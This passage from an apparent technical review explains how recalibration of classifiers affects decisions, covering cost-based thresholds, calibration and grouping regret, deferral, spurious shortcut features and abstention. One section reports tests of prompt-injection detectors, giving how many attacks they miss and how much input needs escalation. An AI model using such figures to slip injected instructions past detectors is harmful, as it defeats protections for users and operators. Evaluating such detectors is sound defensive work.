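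The audit also asked whether the difference in a judge's measured accuracy between tasks could replace recalibration as a safety check. Here "accuracy" means the share of answers that are correct. If a calibrator's average probability matches this share on the old task, the bound described earlier implies that

calibration error on the new task ≥ |change in accuracy| − |change in average probability|

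Suppose accuracy falls from 70% to 40% on a new task, while the average calibrated probability falls only from 70% to 60%. The calibration error must then be at least 60 − 40 = 20 points on that task. A large gap between average probability and accuracy can therefore prove that a calibrator has failed. The calibrator may still have failed when the gap is small, because accuracy alone doesn't determine calibration error.

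The gap was also a weak predictor in practice. Its correlation with the effect of Platt scaling was 0.25, but would have appeared to be 0.44 if Afrin and Shihab had measured the gap with test-set labels. The judge's unadjusted Brier score on the 16 labelled cases was a more reliable warning, because it predicted the error after calibration for both sets of answers and the gap did not.

Afrin and Shihab then turned the inequality into a formal test by subtracting an allowance for sampling error. With 16 labels per task, the allowance was so large that the test never rejected a calibrator in 2,688 checks. In simulations with 1,024 labels from each task, it detected only 13% of the calibrators whose error exceeded 10 points. Reducing the allowance for each average to 5 points would take at least 1,266 labels per task, about 80 times the number needed for the temperature in the table.

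## Can recalibration repair decisions, or only probabilities?

Recalibration can repair decisions that go wrong because the probability at a given score is wrong on average. It can't help when a model gives the same score to cases that need different decisions. The calibrator must also fit the target distribution, because one fitted on source data can turn good decisions into bad ones. Temperature scaling can repair fewer decisions than most calibrators because it never changes a two-class decision at a threshold of 0.5. In a 2026 test of detectors for prompt injection (text that tries to redirect a language model), temperature scaling cut one detector's log loss from 5.06 to 1.10, but the detector still missed 93% of attacks.

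### Turning costs into a threshold

A decision-maker should act on a case when acting has a lower expected cost than not acting. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a probability threshold from this rule. Suppose correct decisions cost nothing, a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F. For a case with probability p of being positive, acting costs (1 − p)F on average and not acting costs pM. Acting is at least as good when

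(1 − p)F ≤ pM

Solving for p gives p ≥ t, where

t = F / (F + M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. If correct decisions also have costs, F and M stand for how much more each error costs than the correct decision.

Suppose that missing a disease has a loss of 9 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, so a clinic should treat patients whose probability of illness is above 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. A model gives some patients a score of 0.05, but 15% of them are ill. The clinic doesn't treat them, and the average loss is 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 per patient. Treating them all would reduce it to 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. A calibrator that maps 0.05 to 0.15 moves these patients above the threshold, so the clinic treats them and avoids the extra loss of 0.5 per patient.

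Costs can also differ from case to case. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card transaction and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves the transaction, it loses the whole amount if the transaction is fraudulent and earns 2% of it otherwise. The bank should refuse a $10 transaction if the probability of fraud is above 0.40, a $100 transaction if it is above 0.15 and a $1,000 transaction if it is above 0.04. The bank therefore needs accurate probabilities over a wide range, whereas the clinic only needs to know whether each patient's probability is above 0.1.

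### How regret splits into two parts

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, work out how much utility a decision-maker loses by using imperfect probabilities. Let c(s) be the true frequency of positives among cases with score s. They compare three rules:

1. The unadjusted rule acts if s ≥ t.
2. The recalibrated rule acts if c(s) ≥ t.
3. The ideal rule acts if the true probability of the individual case is at least t.

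They prove that no rule that uses only the score has a higher expected utility than the recalibrated rule. The regret of the unadjusted rule is therefore the sum of two nonnegative losses. Calibration regret is the utility lost by using the unadjusted rule instead of the recalibrated one, and grouping regret is the utility lost by using the recalibrated rule instead of the ideal one.

Calibration regret has an exact formula. At score s it is

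(F + M) · |c(s) − t| if s and c(s) are on opposite sides of t, and 0 otherwise.

For the patients with a score of 0.05, this gives 10 × |0.15 − 0.10| = 0.5, as before. Suppose the model also gives some patients a score of 0.30 when 60% of them are ill. The gap between score and frequency is 30 points for these patients instead of 10, but the regret is zero because 0.30 and 0.60 are both above 0.1, so the clinic treats them either way.

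A decision-maker can also remove calibration regret by moving the threshold, if c(s) never falls as the score rises. If 10% of patients with a score of 0.03 are ill, treating everyone with a score of at least 0.03 gives the same decisions as recalibrating and treating everyone with a probability of at least 0.1. Elkan recommended a similar adjustment for naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to rank cases correctly but often give probabilities that are too extreme.

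Moving the threshold requires no fewer labels than recalibrating, because finding the new threshold takes the same knowledge of c(s). Each threshold also works for only one ratio of costs, so the bank would need a different one for every transaction size, whereas one recalibrated model can be used for all of them.

### Why grouping loss matters most near the threshold

Recalibration raises the first group's probability from 0.05 to 0.15, so the clinic treats the whole group. Suppose half of the group has a true risk of 0.25 and the other half has a true risk of 0.05. The ideal rule treats only the higher-risk half. Its expected loss is 0.75 per patient in that half and 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 per patient in the other, or 0.60 on average. Treating the whole group has an expected loss of 0.85 per patient, so the grouping regret is 0.25. No function of the score can remove this regret, because all these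 patients have the same score.

Grouping loss alone does not determine grouping regret, which also depends on how many true probabilities lie on the wrong side of the threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore derive bounds. Let G be the grouping loss at score s, measured as the variance of the true probabilities, and write c for c(s). Grouping regret is at least

(F + M) · max(G − V, 0)

where V = (1 − c)(c − t) if c ≥ t, and V = c(t − c) otherwise. It is at most

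½(F + M) · (√(G + (c − t)²) − |c − t|)

V is the largest variance the true probabilities can have while all staying on the same side of the threshold as their average. If c is above t, the variance reaches V when some cases have a true probability of exactly t and the rest have a true probability of 1. If the variance is greater than V, some cases must be on the other side, and the recalibrated rule makes the wrong decision for them. The upper bound comes from the most harmful distribution with the same mean and variance.

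The table shows the bounds for three groups of patients. In each group, half the patients have the lower risk and half have the higher risk, so the variance is 0.01. The threshold is still 0.1.

| True frequency at the score | Risks in the two halves | Lower bound | Grouping regret | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00 and 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 and 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
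| 0.60 | 0.50 and 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

When the average is at the threshold, any variation puts some cases on each side, so treating them all alike must be wrong for some. When the average is far from the threshold, the same variation usually leaves every case on the same side. Calibration regret, by contrast, is small when c is close to t, because acting and not acting then have nearly the same expected loss. If recalibrated probabilities cluster near the threshold, a better calibrator will therefore improve the decisions little.

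### Measuring the two parts

An analyst can estimate c(s) from labelled data by sorting cases into bins by score. Grouping loss is harder to estimate because the true probability of an individual case is unknown. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) estimates part of it by dividing cases with similar scores into regions according to their features. If 60% of the cases with a score of 0.7 are positive in one region and 80% in another, the model's scores don't reflect a real difference between the regions.

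The result is a lower bound, because true probabilities can also vary within a region. The method subtracts the variation that comes only from putting different scores in the same bin. This estimator detected grouping loss in pre-trained image and language models, notably under distribution shift.

In their 2025 study, Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested whether the regret formulas predict how much adjusting a model improves decisions. They used six pre-trained hate-speech detectors and 14 datasets. A platform harms its reputation if it misses hate speech, and loses content and users if it removes harmless posts. The researchers used 11 thresholds, from 0.01 to 0.99, to represent different ways of weighing these harms. For each dataset, they fitted the calibrators on one labelled part and measured the change in utility on the rest.

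Estimated calibration regret closely tracked the utility gained from isotonic regression, with an r² of 0.88. ECE and three other measures of calibration error correlated very poorly with the gain from any of the five calibrators tested. The regret estimate has an advantage in this comparison because its formula includes the threshold and the costs. A detector's ECE on a dataset is the same at all 11 thresholds, but recalibration may change many decisions at one threshold and none at another.

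They also tried four methods that use the text's features as well as the score. One retrained the detector's last layer, two trained a new model (a random forest or boosted trees) on the features and the detector's probability, and the fourth was their own correction, described below. The estimated grouping regret explained about half of the variation in these methods' improvement over isotonic regression (r² ≈ 0.5), while ECE, the Brier score and AUROC each explained at most 10%. The correlation is weaker partly because the estimate is the midpoint of two bounds and the estimator captures only some of the grouping loss.

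More elaborate calibrators didn't improve decisions further. Isotonic regression gave larger utility gains than the other four calibrators, including two newer methods, and ran at least ten times faster. Retraining the last layer or adding a new model gave larger gains but took much more computing time, with the boosted trees taking about 10 million times as much as isotonic regression.

### Correcting each region separately

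Perez-Lebel and colleagues' own correction reuses the regions from the grouping-loss estimate. It replaces each score with the frequency of positives among cases that have a similar score and fall in the same region:

1. Sort the labelled cases into 15 bins with equal numbers of cases.
2. In each bin, use half of the data to fit a small decision tree on the features in the network's second-to-last layer. The tree divides the bin into at most five regions.
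3. Use the other half to estimate the frequency of positives in each region.
4. Give each new case the frequency of its region if the estimated grouping regret is above 0.02, both overall and in its bin. Otherwise, use isotonic regression.

In the clinic example, a tree that separated the two halves would replace the shared probability of 0.15 with 0.05 for one half and 0.25 for the other, so the clinic would treat only the patients who need it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that if the region frequencies are exact, the correction calibrates the model, never increases its grouping loss, and gives decisions at least as good as those from ordinary recalibration.

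In practice the frequencies are estimates, and the method can require up to 75 of them. A few dozen labelled cases can be enough to fit a temperature, but here they would leave many regions with no data. In the hate-speech tests, the method used fewer resources than retraining the last layer or adding a new model, but gave smaller gains.

### The calibrator must fit the target distribution

Recalibration is guaranteed never to worsen a decision only if c(s) is the true frequency in the distribution where the decision-maker uses the model. In the hate-speech tests, Perez-Lebel and colleagues fitted each calibrator on labelled data from the same dataset they tested it on. The guarantee does not extend to a calibrator fitted on source data.

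Suppose the clinic's calibrator, which turns 0.05 into 0.15, is used at a hospital where only 5% of patients with an original score of 0.05 are ill. The hospital treats these patients at an average loss of 0.95, when not treating them would give an average loss of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. The original score would have led to the right decision, so the calibrator adds a regret of 0.5 per patient.

A calibrator can also be inaccurate and still give the best decision available from the score. If 30% of patients who score 0.05 at another hospital are ill, a recalibrated probability of 0.15 is half the true frequency, but it is still correctly above the decision threshold of 0.1. In Su and colleagues' tests on unseen subtypes, temperatures fitted on source data removed only part of the calibration error. Whether a partial correction is enough to give the best decision depends on the threshold.

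### Deciding which cases to send for review

Many systems can also defer a case to a person or a stronger model. If the reviewer is always right, the system should defer whenever its own decision has a higher expected loss than a review. Suppose a review has a loss of 0.2 in the clinic example. Dismissing a patient has an expected loss of 9p, which exceeds 0.2 when p is above 0.022. Treating a patient has an expected loss of 1 − p, which exceeds 0.2 when p is below 0.8. The clinic should therefore dismiss patients with p below 0.022, treat those with p above 0.8 and review the rest. Miscalibration can cause errors at either boundary.

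Recalibration can correct how many cases a system defers, but it does little to correct how the system ranks them. If reviewers can check only 100 cases, a calibrator that preserves the order of the confidences sends them the same 100 cases as before.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. They compare each one with an ideal version that accepts all its correct predictions before any of its errors. If a classifier is right on 80% of all cases, its ideal version is 100% accurate when it answers 80% of them and 89% accurate when it answers 90%. Real classifiers fall short of this ideal for several reasons, including labels that no model could predict, limited model capacity, poor ranking and distribution shift.

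In tests with three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered ECE but left the shortfall largely unchanged. Averaging five networks reduced the shortfall the most, because averaging can change which predictions are most confident. The shortfall also grew as damage to CIFAR-10 images worsened. Declining to answer therefore protects less under shift, when the classifier makes more errors.

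### Prompt-injection detectors

In *From Detection to Decision* (October 2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues tested whether better probabilities lead to better security decisions. One of their detectors was the larger, 86-million-parameter version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 classifier. They fitted its temperature on 2,000 examples and tested it on 47,611 others, of which 41,981 (88%) were attacks.

| Measure | Unadjusted | After temperature scaling |
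|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 5.06 | 1.10 |
| Brier score | 0.817 | 0.439 |
| ECE | 82.1% | 57.1% |
| Average attack probability given to missed attacks | 0.011 | 0.287 |
| AUROC | 0.757 | 0.757 |
| Attacks missed at a threshold of 0.5 | 93.2% | 93.2% |

The scaled probabilities were still poor, although the log loss fell by almost 80%. A detector that always output 0.5 would have a log loss of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25.

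Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it keeps every probability on the same side of 0.5, and the number of missed attacks didn't change at that threshold. It can change decisions at other thresholds. For example, a temperature of about 5 raises a probability of 0.011 to 0.287, so a system with a threshold of 0.1 would block an input that it would otherwise allow. Platt scaling could catch more attacks even at 0.5 by raising all the probabilities. Either change would also block more harmless inputs.

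The attack rate affects log loss, the Brier score and ECE, because attacks with low scores made up most of the test data. It doesn't explain the miss rate, which is calculated only from attacks, but it helps explain how many inputs needed review. Lan and colleagues sent the least certain inputs to a language model for a final decision, and had to send 91.9% of all inputs to miss at most 1% of attacks.

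If the detector applies a threshold of 0.5 to every input that the system doesn't escalate, the system must escalate nearly all of the 39,119 attacks that the detector misses, which make up about 81% of the test inputs. Only about 3,860 inputs avoided review, so the system must have escalated at least 31% of the 5,630 harmless inputs. The system would escalate a smaller share of inputs if there were fewer attacks, but it would still have to escalate more than a third if attacks made up 10% of inputs and the scores within each class stayed the same.

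Poor ranking limits what a threshold, or any calibrator that preserves the order of scores, can achieve. A threshold that flagged 1% of harmless inputs caught only 1.2% of attacks, barely better than flagging inputs at random. Adding an intercept would let the system catch more attacks, but it would also raise more false alarms, and the trade-off between them wouldn't improve.

Two detectors with different rankings also needed heavy escalation. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 required 92.5% escalation. Jev, a commercial model whose developer trained it to give calibrated probabilities, had a better AUROC of 0.871 and missed 65% of attacks at a threshold of 0.5, but still required 92.6% escalation. Lan and colleagues give no confidence intervals and don't treat these small differences as meaningful.

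The reviewer was GPT-5.5 with a threshold chosen to avoid missed attacks, and it flagged 98.6% of the harmless inputs in its calibration data. The combined systems blocked 41 to 46% of harmless inputs in the main test.

The fitted temperature also appears to have been wrong for the test data. The fitting procedure allowed temperatures up to 20, and a temperature of 20 would have given a log loss of at most 0.95 on the test inputs. The calibration examples therefore probably had a different mix of inputs than the test data. Scaling lowered ECE from 98% to 71% on the benchmark that supplied most of the attacks, but raised it from 18% to 34% on a benchmark with only attacks and from 7% to 30% on a small one with only harmless inputs.

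### Deferral in river monitoring

Better ranking doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, a level that can harm salmon. It was right on 92.7% of 1,208 test days. They assigned a loss of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. If the reviewer is always right, the system should defer a "safe" prediction when its probability of error is above 1/100, and a "warm" prediction when it is above 1/3.

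A separate model estimated the probability of error from six signals, including the classifier's confidence, disagreement within an ensemble and distance from the training data. It ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's confidence alone, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869, but its decisions cost more, at 0.567 per day against 0.416. It sent 44% of days for review, compared with 31% for the rule based on confidence alone.

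The combined model had to estimate error probabilities accurately around the 0.01 threshold, but it had only 1,195 training examples, about 8% of them errors. AUROC measures ranking over all cases, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities near that threshold are accurate.

Recalibration improved decisions for some classifiers. Across 12 other classifiers, recalibrated confidence gave a lower average decision loss than raw confidence for six, and the combined model also did so for six. The difference in average loss between recalibrated confidence and the combined model was too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the combined model's advantage over raw confidence, where it had one, may therefore have come from recalibration rather than the extra signals.

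Deferring cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the classifier on those cases. For the days that the combined model deferred, the break-even accuracy was 93%. In simulations, a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered the system's overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

Yu and colleagues then moved the classifier to ten other river stations without recalibrating it. Its error rate rose to between 34% and 83%, but the confidence rule deferred only 8% to 36% of days. A check for inputs unlike the training data flagged all days at every station, so the system using it reviewed every day, at a cost of 1 per day. With a perfect reviewer, reviewing every day had the lowest cost of the policies tested at eight of the ten stations.

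The check detected the shift but did not help choose which days to review when capacity was limited. When a reviewer who was right 95% of the time could review half the days, the average cost was 1.773 if the combined model chose the days, 1.778 if they were chosen by confidence, and 1.865 with no review.

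## What does recalibration do to a model that relies on a spurious feature?

Recalibration can correct the probabilities of a model that relies on a spurious feature, but the model still relies on that feature. In the example below, a spurious feature that was right 90% of the time becomes uninformative. The model's accuracy falls to 50%, and temperature scaling doesn't change it. Isotonic regression makes the model perfectly calibrated but only 62.5% accurate, although a stable feature alone would give 75%. Recalibration does better when the spurious feature has weakened but is still the more informative of the two.

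### A calibrated model that follows the shortcut

Suppose half of all patients have a collapsed lung, and a model takes two features of each X-ray as input. The stable feature is a visible sign of collapse, which 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones have at every hospital. The shortcut is a chest drain, which 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have in the training data. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the two features are independent.

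Half the patients are ill, so the odds of illness start at 1. The sign multiplies the odds by 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, and a drain multiplies them by 9. The absence of either divides the odds by the same factor. A patient with both has odds of 27, or a probability of 27/28 = 0.964. A patient with only a drain has odds of 9/3 = 3, or a probability of 0.75.

These are the true probabilities in the training data, so a model that outputs them has the lowest possible log loss and is perfectly calibrated. It is also 90% accurate. But it predicts illness exactly when the patient has a drain, because the sign is never strong enough to outweigh the drain.

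At a new hospital, half of the ill and half of the healthy patients have a drain. The drain now carries no information, and the true probability depends only on the sign. Each of the four kinds of patient makes up a quarter of the total.

| Patient has | Model's probability | Ill in training data | Ill at new hospital | After temperature scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
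| Sign and drain | 0.964 | 96.4% | 75% | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Drain only | 0.75 | 75% | 25% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Sign only | 0.25 | 25% | 75% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.036 | 3.6% | 25% | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The model's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, and its ECE rises from 0 to (0.214 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.214) / 4 = 0.36.

### Fitting calibrators at the new hospital

A calibrator fitted on the training distribution would change nothing, because the model is already calibrated there. Suppose instead that the analyst has enough labelled patients from the new hospital to fit any calibrator.

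Temperature scaling then gives T ≈ 5.3 and cuts ECE from 0.36 to 0.20. Every probability stays on the same side of 0.5, so accuracy remains 50%. Log loss falls from 0.99 to 0.67, barely better than the 0.69 of a model that always outputs 0.5. Platt scaling gives the same result because the errors for ill and healthy patients are symmetric, so the best intercept is zero.

Isotonic regression fits a probability that never falls as the score rises. The true frequency falls from 75% at a score of 0.25 to 25% at a score of 0.75, so the method pools the patients with these two scores and gives them all a probability of 0.5. The recalibrated model is perfectly calibrated. Its predictions are right for 75% of the patients with both features or neither, and for 50% of the rest, whichever class it predicts for them, so its overall accuracy is 62.5%.

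The 12.5-point shortfall from 75% is grouping regret. If both kinds of error are equally bad, any single decision for the patients who now share a probability of 0.5 is wrong half the time. Separate decisions for those with only the sign and those with only a drain would be wrong a quarter of the time. These patients are half of the total, so the 25-point difference among them is 12.5 points across all patients.

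The original scores did not have this problem. Each of the four scores belongs to one kind of patient, so the model has no grouping loss, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues define it, until isotonic regression pools the two middle scores. A calibrator whose output could fall as well as rise with the score, such as one that replaces each score with the frequency observed at that score, would restore the full 75%. This works only if the scores are distinct. If the drain had been right only 75% of the time in training, as the sign is, the model would have given 0.5 both to patients with only a drain and to patients with only the sign, and no function of the score could separate them. A real network combines many features into one score, so such overlaps are likely.

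The shortcut can also reverse. On a ward where most patients with a drain have already recovered, 10% of the ill and 90% of the healthy might have one. The unadjusted model is then 10% accurate. Temperature scaling raises T without limit, which moves every probability towards 0.5 but leaves 90% of the predictions wrong. Isotonic regression returns exactly 0.5 for everyone, which is calibrated but doesn't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones. Platt scaling does better because its slope can be negative. It fits a slope of about −0.85 and reaches 90% accuracy, though ECE is still 0.23. The recalibrated model treats a drain as evidence of health, so it still depends on the drain and would fail again at a hospital where the original link holds.

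### Why the standard shift corrections change nothing

The change at the new hospital is neither covariate shift nor label shift. Among patients with only a drain, the share who are ill falls from 75% to 25%, which rules out covariate shift. Among ill patients, the share who have a drain falls from 90% to 50%, which rules out label shift.

Both standard corrections therefore leave the model unchanged. Importance weighting gives each patient with only a drain a weight of 0.25 / 0.15 = 1.67, because such patients have become more common. But 75% of them are ill in the labelled source data, whatever their weight, so the weighted calibrator still maps 0.75 to 0.75. The EM procedure compares the model's average probability on the new patients with the old share of ill patients. Both are 50%, so it stops at the first step. The ECE remains 0.36, and neither method's output would show this to the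 analyst.

Within each drain group, the shift is a label shift. Among patients with a drain, for example, the share who are ill falls from 90% to 50%, but the sign stays as common as before among both the ill and the healthy. A correction that uses the group can exploit this.

### Good calibration on source data says little about shortcuts

In the example, a model that used only the drain would output 0.9 and 0.1, and a model that used only the sign would output 0.75 and 0.25. These two models and the one that uses both features are all perfectly calibrated on the training distribution, with an ECE of 0, but only the sign-only model stays calibrated at the new hospital. Log loss on source data does differ between the models, but it is lower for a model that uses the shortcut: 0.28 with both features, compared with 0.56 for the sign-only model.

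Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, explain why ordinary training tends to produce calibration within groups as well as overall. They define a model's calibration gap as the average distance between its score and the frequency of positives among cases with the same score in the same group. For squared loss, they prove that

calibration gap ≤ 4 · √(L − L*)

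where L is the model's expected loss and L* is the loss of the best possible predictor that knows both the features and the group. The excess loss L − L* is the average squared distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. If it is small, the probabilities can't be far off on average in any large group. For a single group that makes up a share p of the data, the bound is 2 · √((L − L*) / p).

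The bound is loose unless the model is close to the best possible one. An excess loss of 0.0001 limits the overall gap to 0.04, and the gap in a group with 5% of the cases to 0.09. At an excess loss of 0.01, the overall limit is 0.4, which rules out little. In practice, the gap can be small even when the bound is loose. Liu and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict which of 48,842 people earned more than $50,000. Even without gender as an input, the confidence intervals for men and women overlapped in every decile of the scores.

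Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary training calibrates a model by group when the model is flexible enough, there are enough data, and the features roughly reveal the group. A shortcut meets the last condition almost by definition, since a model can exploit a drain only if it can detect one. The theorem applies to the distribution on which the loss is small, so it doesn't guarantee calibration by group at the new hospital. Liu and colleagues also warn that a predictor calibrated by group isn't necessarily good, because it can achieve this by giving every member of a group the group's average outcome, as the drain-only model does.

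If the analyst knows which patients have a drain, comparing healthy patients with and without one in the source data would reveal the model's dependence on the drain. The model's average probability of illness is 0.80 for healthy patients with a drain and 0.09 for those without. Liu and colleagues prove that any nearly optimal model will have such a gap when the groups have different rates of illness and the outcome isn't fully predictable. The gap doesn't prove that the feature is spurious, because a genuine risk factor would also produce one.

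There is some evidence that text classifiers can have low ECE while relying on shortcuts. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, fine-tuned five BERT-era language models on eight classification tasks. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if the words that influenced it most were also among the words most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. On AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, all five models had an ECE of about 1%, and between 92% and 97% of their predictions relied on shortcuts by this measure.

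On a hate-speech task, Bihani and Rayz found that ECE ranged from 36% to 48% while the share of shortcut predictions stayed almost the same, at 92 to 95%. They attribute the difference in ECE to whether the shortcuts led to correct answers. ECE therefore followed the accuracy of the shortcuts rather than how much the models used them, which supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts. Their measure of shortcut use also counts legitimate evidence, and would include "awesome" in a film review even though the word is a good reason to call the review positive.

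### Opposite errors that cancel

At the new hospital, the unadjusted model's average probability is 0.86 for patients with a drain and 0.14 for those without, although half of each group is ill. The errors are equal and opposite, so the average over all patients is exactly right. They still raise ECE because no patient with a drain gets the same score as a patient without one.

After isotonic regression, some patients with a drain and some without share a predicted probability of 0.5. Of these, 25% of those with a drain are ill, compared with 75% of those without. The errors cancel when the groups are pooled, so pooled ECE is 0, but ECE within each drain group is 0.125. An analyst who checked only pooled ECE would think that recalibration had solved the problem.

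Kina and Petersen use the result on group calibration to explain the opposite errors in their pneumothorax classifier. One of their models, a fine-tuned DenseNet, had an AUROC of 0.23 on patients who had either a drain or a pneumothorax but not both. It usually ranked a healthy patient with a drain above a sick patient without one. A calibrator that applies the same increasing function to all scores cannot reverse that order.

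Calibration errors can go in the same direction in both groups. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, the pneumothorax classifier was overconfident for patients with and without a drain, and slightly better calibrated for those with one. Disease was more common in the test set (10.4%) than in the training data (3.1%). That alone would make the probabilities too low, so the overconfidence probably has another cause. The drain labels for healthy patients came from another classifier and were unreliable. Three of the five images the researchers inspected were labelled "no drain" but contained one.

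Opposite errors can also occur in groups that nobody has defined. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for them by estimating

δ(x) = E[Y − f(X) | X = x]

which is negative where the model's probability is too high and positive where it is too low. One labelled case says little about δ, so they train a network to place inputs with similar errors close together and then average Y − f(X) over neighbours. In a simulation with three clusters of inputs, one too high, one too low and one correct, the pooled reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, but the estimate had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

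Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied the method to 12 language models on four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 combinations, calibration error in the worst region was at least 6 points higher than in the pooled data, and that region contained 41% of the test cases on average. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression reduced the pooled error, but their effect within regions was less consistent, and they often worsened calibration in regions that were already well calibrated. They don't establish what causes the errors in each region, so spurious features may not be the cause.

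Pooled ECE can also hide errors that are all in the same direction if they occur in a small group. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, fine-tuned a small language model to detect toxic comments. Such models often treat the mention of a social group as a sign of toxicity. ECE was 1.3% over 20,000 test comments, 91% of which mentioned no such group. Among comments that mentioned one, ECE ranged from 3.9% for women to 14.4% for Jewish people. The fitted temperature was 1.0, so temperature scaling left the model's probabilities unchanged.

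Part of this difference is noise. The groups contained 83 to 566 comments, which Surana divided into 15 bins, and ECE is biased upward in samples that small. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data, don't remove this bias. The error rates are more reliable evidence of a problem. The classifier was wrong 20 percentage points more often on comments that mentioned white people than on comments that mentioned no group.

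### Abstention can widen the gap between groups

One safeguard against unreliable probabilities is to act only on the model's most confident predictions. Suppose the model at the new hospital abstains on the less confident half, the patients with only a drain or only the sign. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, but it classifies every remaining ill patient without a drain as healthy, and abstaining on more patients would not change that.

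Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found similar behaviour in five datasets with known spurious features, including Waterbirds and a set of chest X-rays. They defined groups by label and spurious feature together. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more, but the worst group gained much less or even lost:

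- On CelebA, where the task is to classify hair colour and the spurious feature is gender, worst-group accuracy fell. The more confident the model was about members of that group, the more often it was wrong.
- On Waterbirds, the chest X-rays and a set of online comments, worst-group accuracy rose at some abstention rates and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised worst-group accuracy from 65% to 75%. The second-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

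Jones and colleagues measured how unequal the benefit was by comparing each model with a hypothetical one that makes the same number of correct and incorrect predictions at each threshold but spreads them over the groups at random. The real models did substantially worse on the worst group.

Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence when its prediction is correct and the negative of its confidence when the prediction is wrong. Confidence is measured on the logit scale, so a probability of 0.5 counts as zero. Abstaining removes the cases with margins near zero. If a group's margins follow a bell curve centred above zero, most of the remaining predictions are correct and accuracy rises, but if the curve is centred below zero, most are wrong and accuracy falls. They prove this for a broad family of symmetric distributions, in which whether accuracy rises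 or falls depends only on whether the group's accuracy is above 50% before any abstention.

With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change the predictions or the order of the confidences, so every group's accuracy at any given abstention rate stays the same.

The toxicity classifier also gave confident wrong answers. When it abstained on the least confident 20% of comments, its overall error rate fell from 5.4% to 1.3%. The gap between comments mentioning Muslims and comments mentioning no group shrank from 9 points to 1, but the gap for comments mentioning white people shrank only from 20 points to 14.

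### When recalibration still helps

Recalibration works well in the example if the drain is less informative than before but still more informative than the sign. The rows of the table differ in how often the drain is right at the new hospital. Isotonic regression has an ECE of 0 in every row.

| Drain is right | ECE, unadjusted | ECE, temperature scaling | Accuracy, unadjusted or temperature scaling | Accuracy, isotonic regression | Best accuracy from both features |
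|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 0 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 0.27 | 0.15 | 60% | 67.5% | 75% |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.20 | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.40 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

When the drain is right 80% of the time, the true probabilities for the four kinds of patient are 0.92, 0.57, 0.43 and 0.08. These are in the same order as the model's scores, so isotonic regression recovers them exactly, and following the drain is still the best rule at a threshold of 0.5. If the drain is right less than 75% of the time, the order changes, because a patient with only the sign is more likely to be ill than one with only a drain. Isotonic regression then pools patients who need different decisions.

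An analyst with labelled target data can look for this change in the reliability diagram. If the observed frequency falls by more than chance would explain as the score rises over some range, an increasing calibrator will have to pool cases there. A rising curve is less conclusive, because patients with different risks may already share a score.

Even when the drain is uninformative, recalibration can repair decisions at some thresholds. The clinic in the earlier example treats anyone whose predicted probability of illness is above 0.1. The unadjusted model gives patients with neither feature a probability of 0.036, so the clinic sends them home, although 25% of them are ill. Temperature scaling raises their probability to 0.35, so the clinic treats them. All four kinds of patient have a true risk of at least 25%, so the best policy is to treat everyone, which the clinic does when it uses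 the recalibrated model. The model still can't rank the patients correctly, but this doesn't affect who gets treated at this threshold.

Recalibration can also reduce calibration errors within subgroups when there is no shift between the calibration and test data. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) compares temperature scaling, Platt scaling and a method that corrects subgroups one at a time, on CelebA and on online comments. Platt scaling did well, especially by ECE, and the subgroup method was competitive on errors within subgroups. Temperature scaling was less reliable in some of the CelebA tests. Futami and Ishida suggest this is because one temperature can't correct errors that differ between subgroups. In each setting, the method that improved calibration most caused no large loss of accuracy.

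However, their measure of subgroup error gives little weight to small groups. It multiplies the average error in a group by the group's share of the data, so a group with 1% of the cases can add at most 0.01, even if the model predicts the wrong class with full confidence in every one of them.

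## Can a correction that uses the group remove the shortcut?

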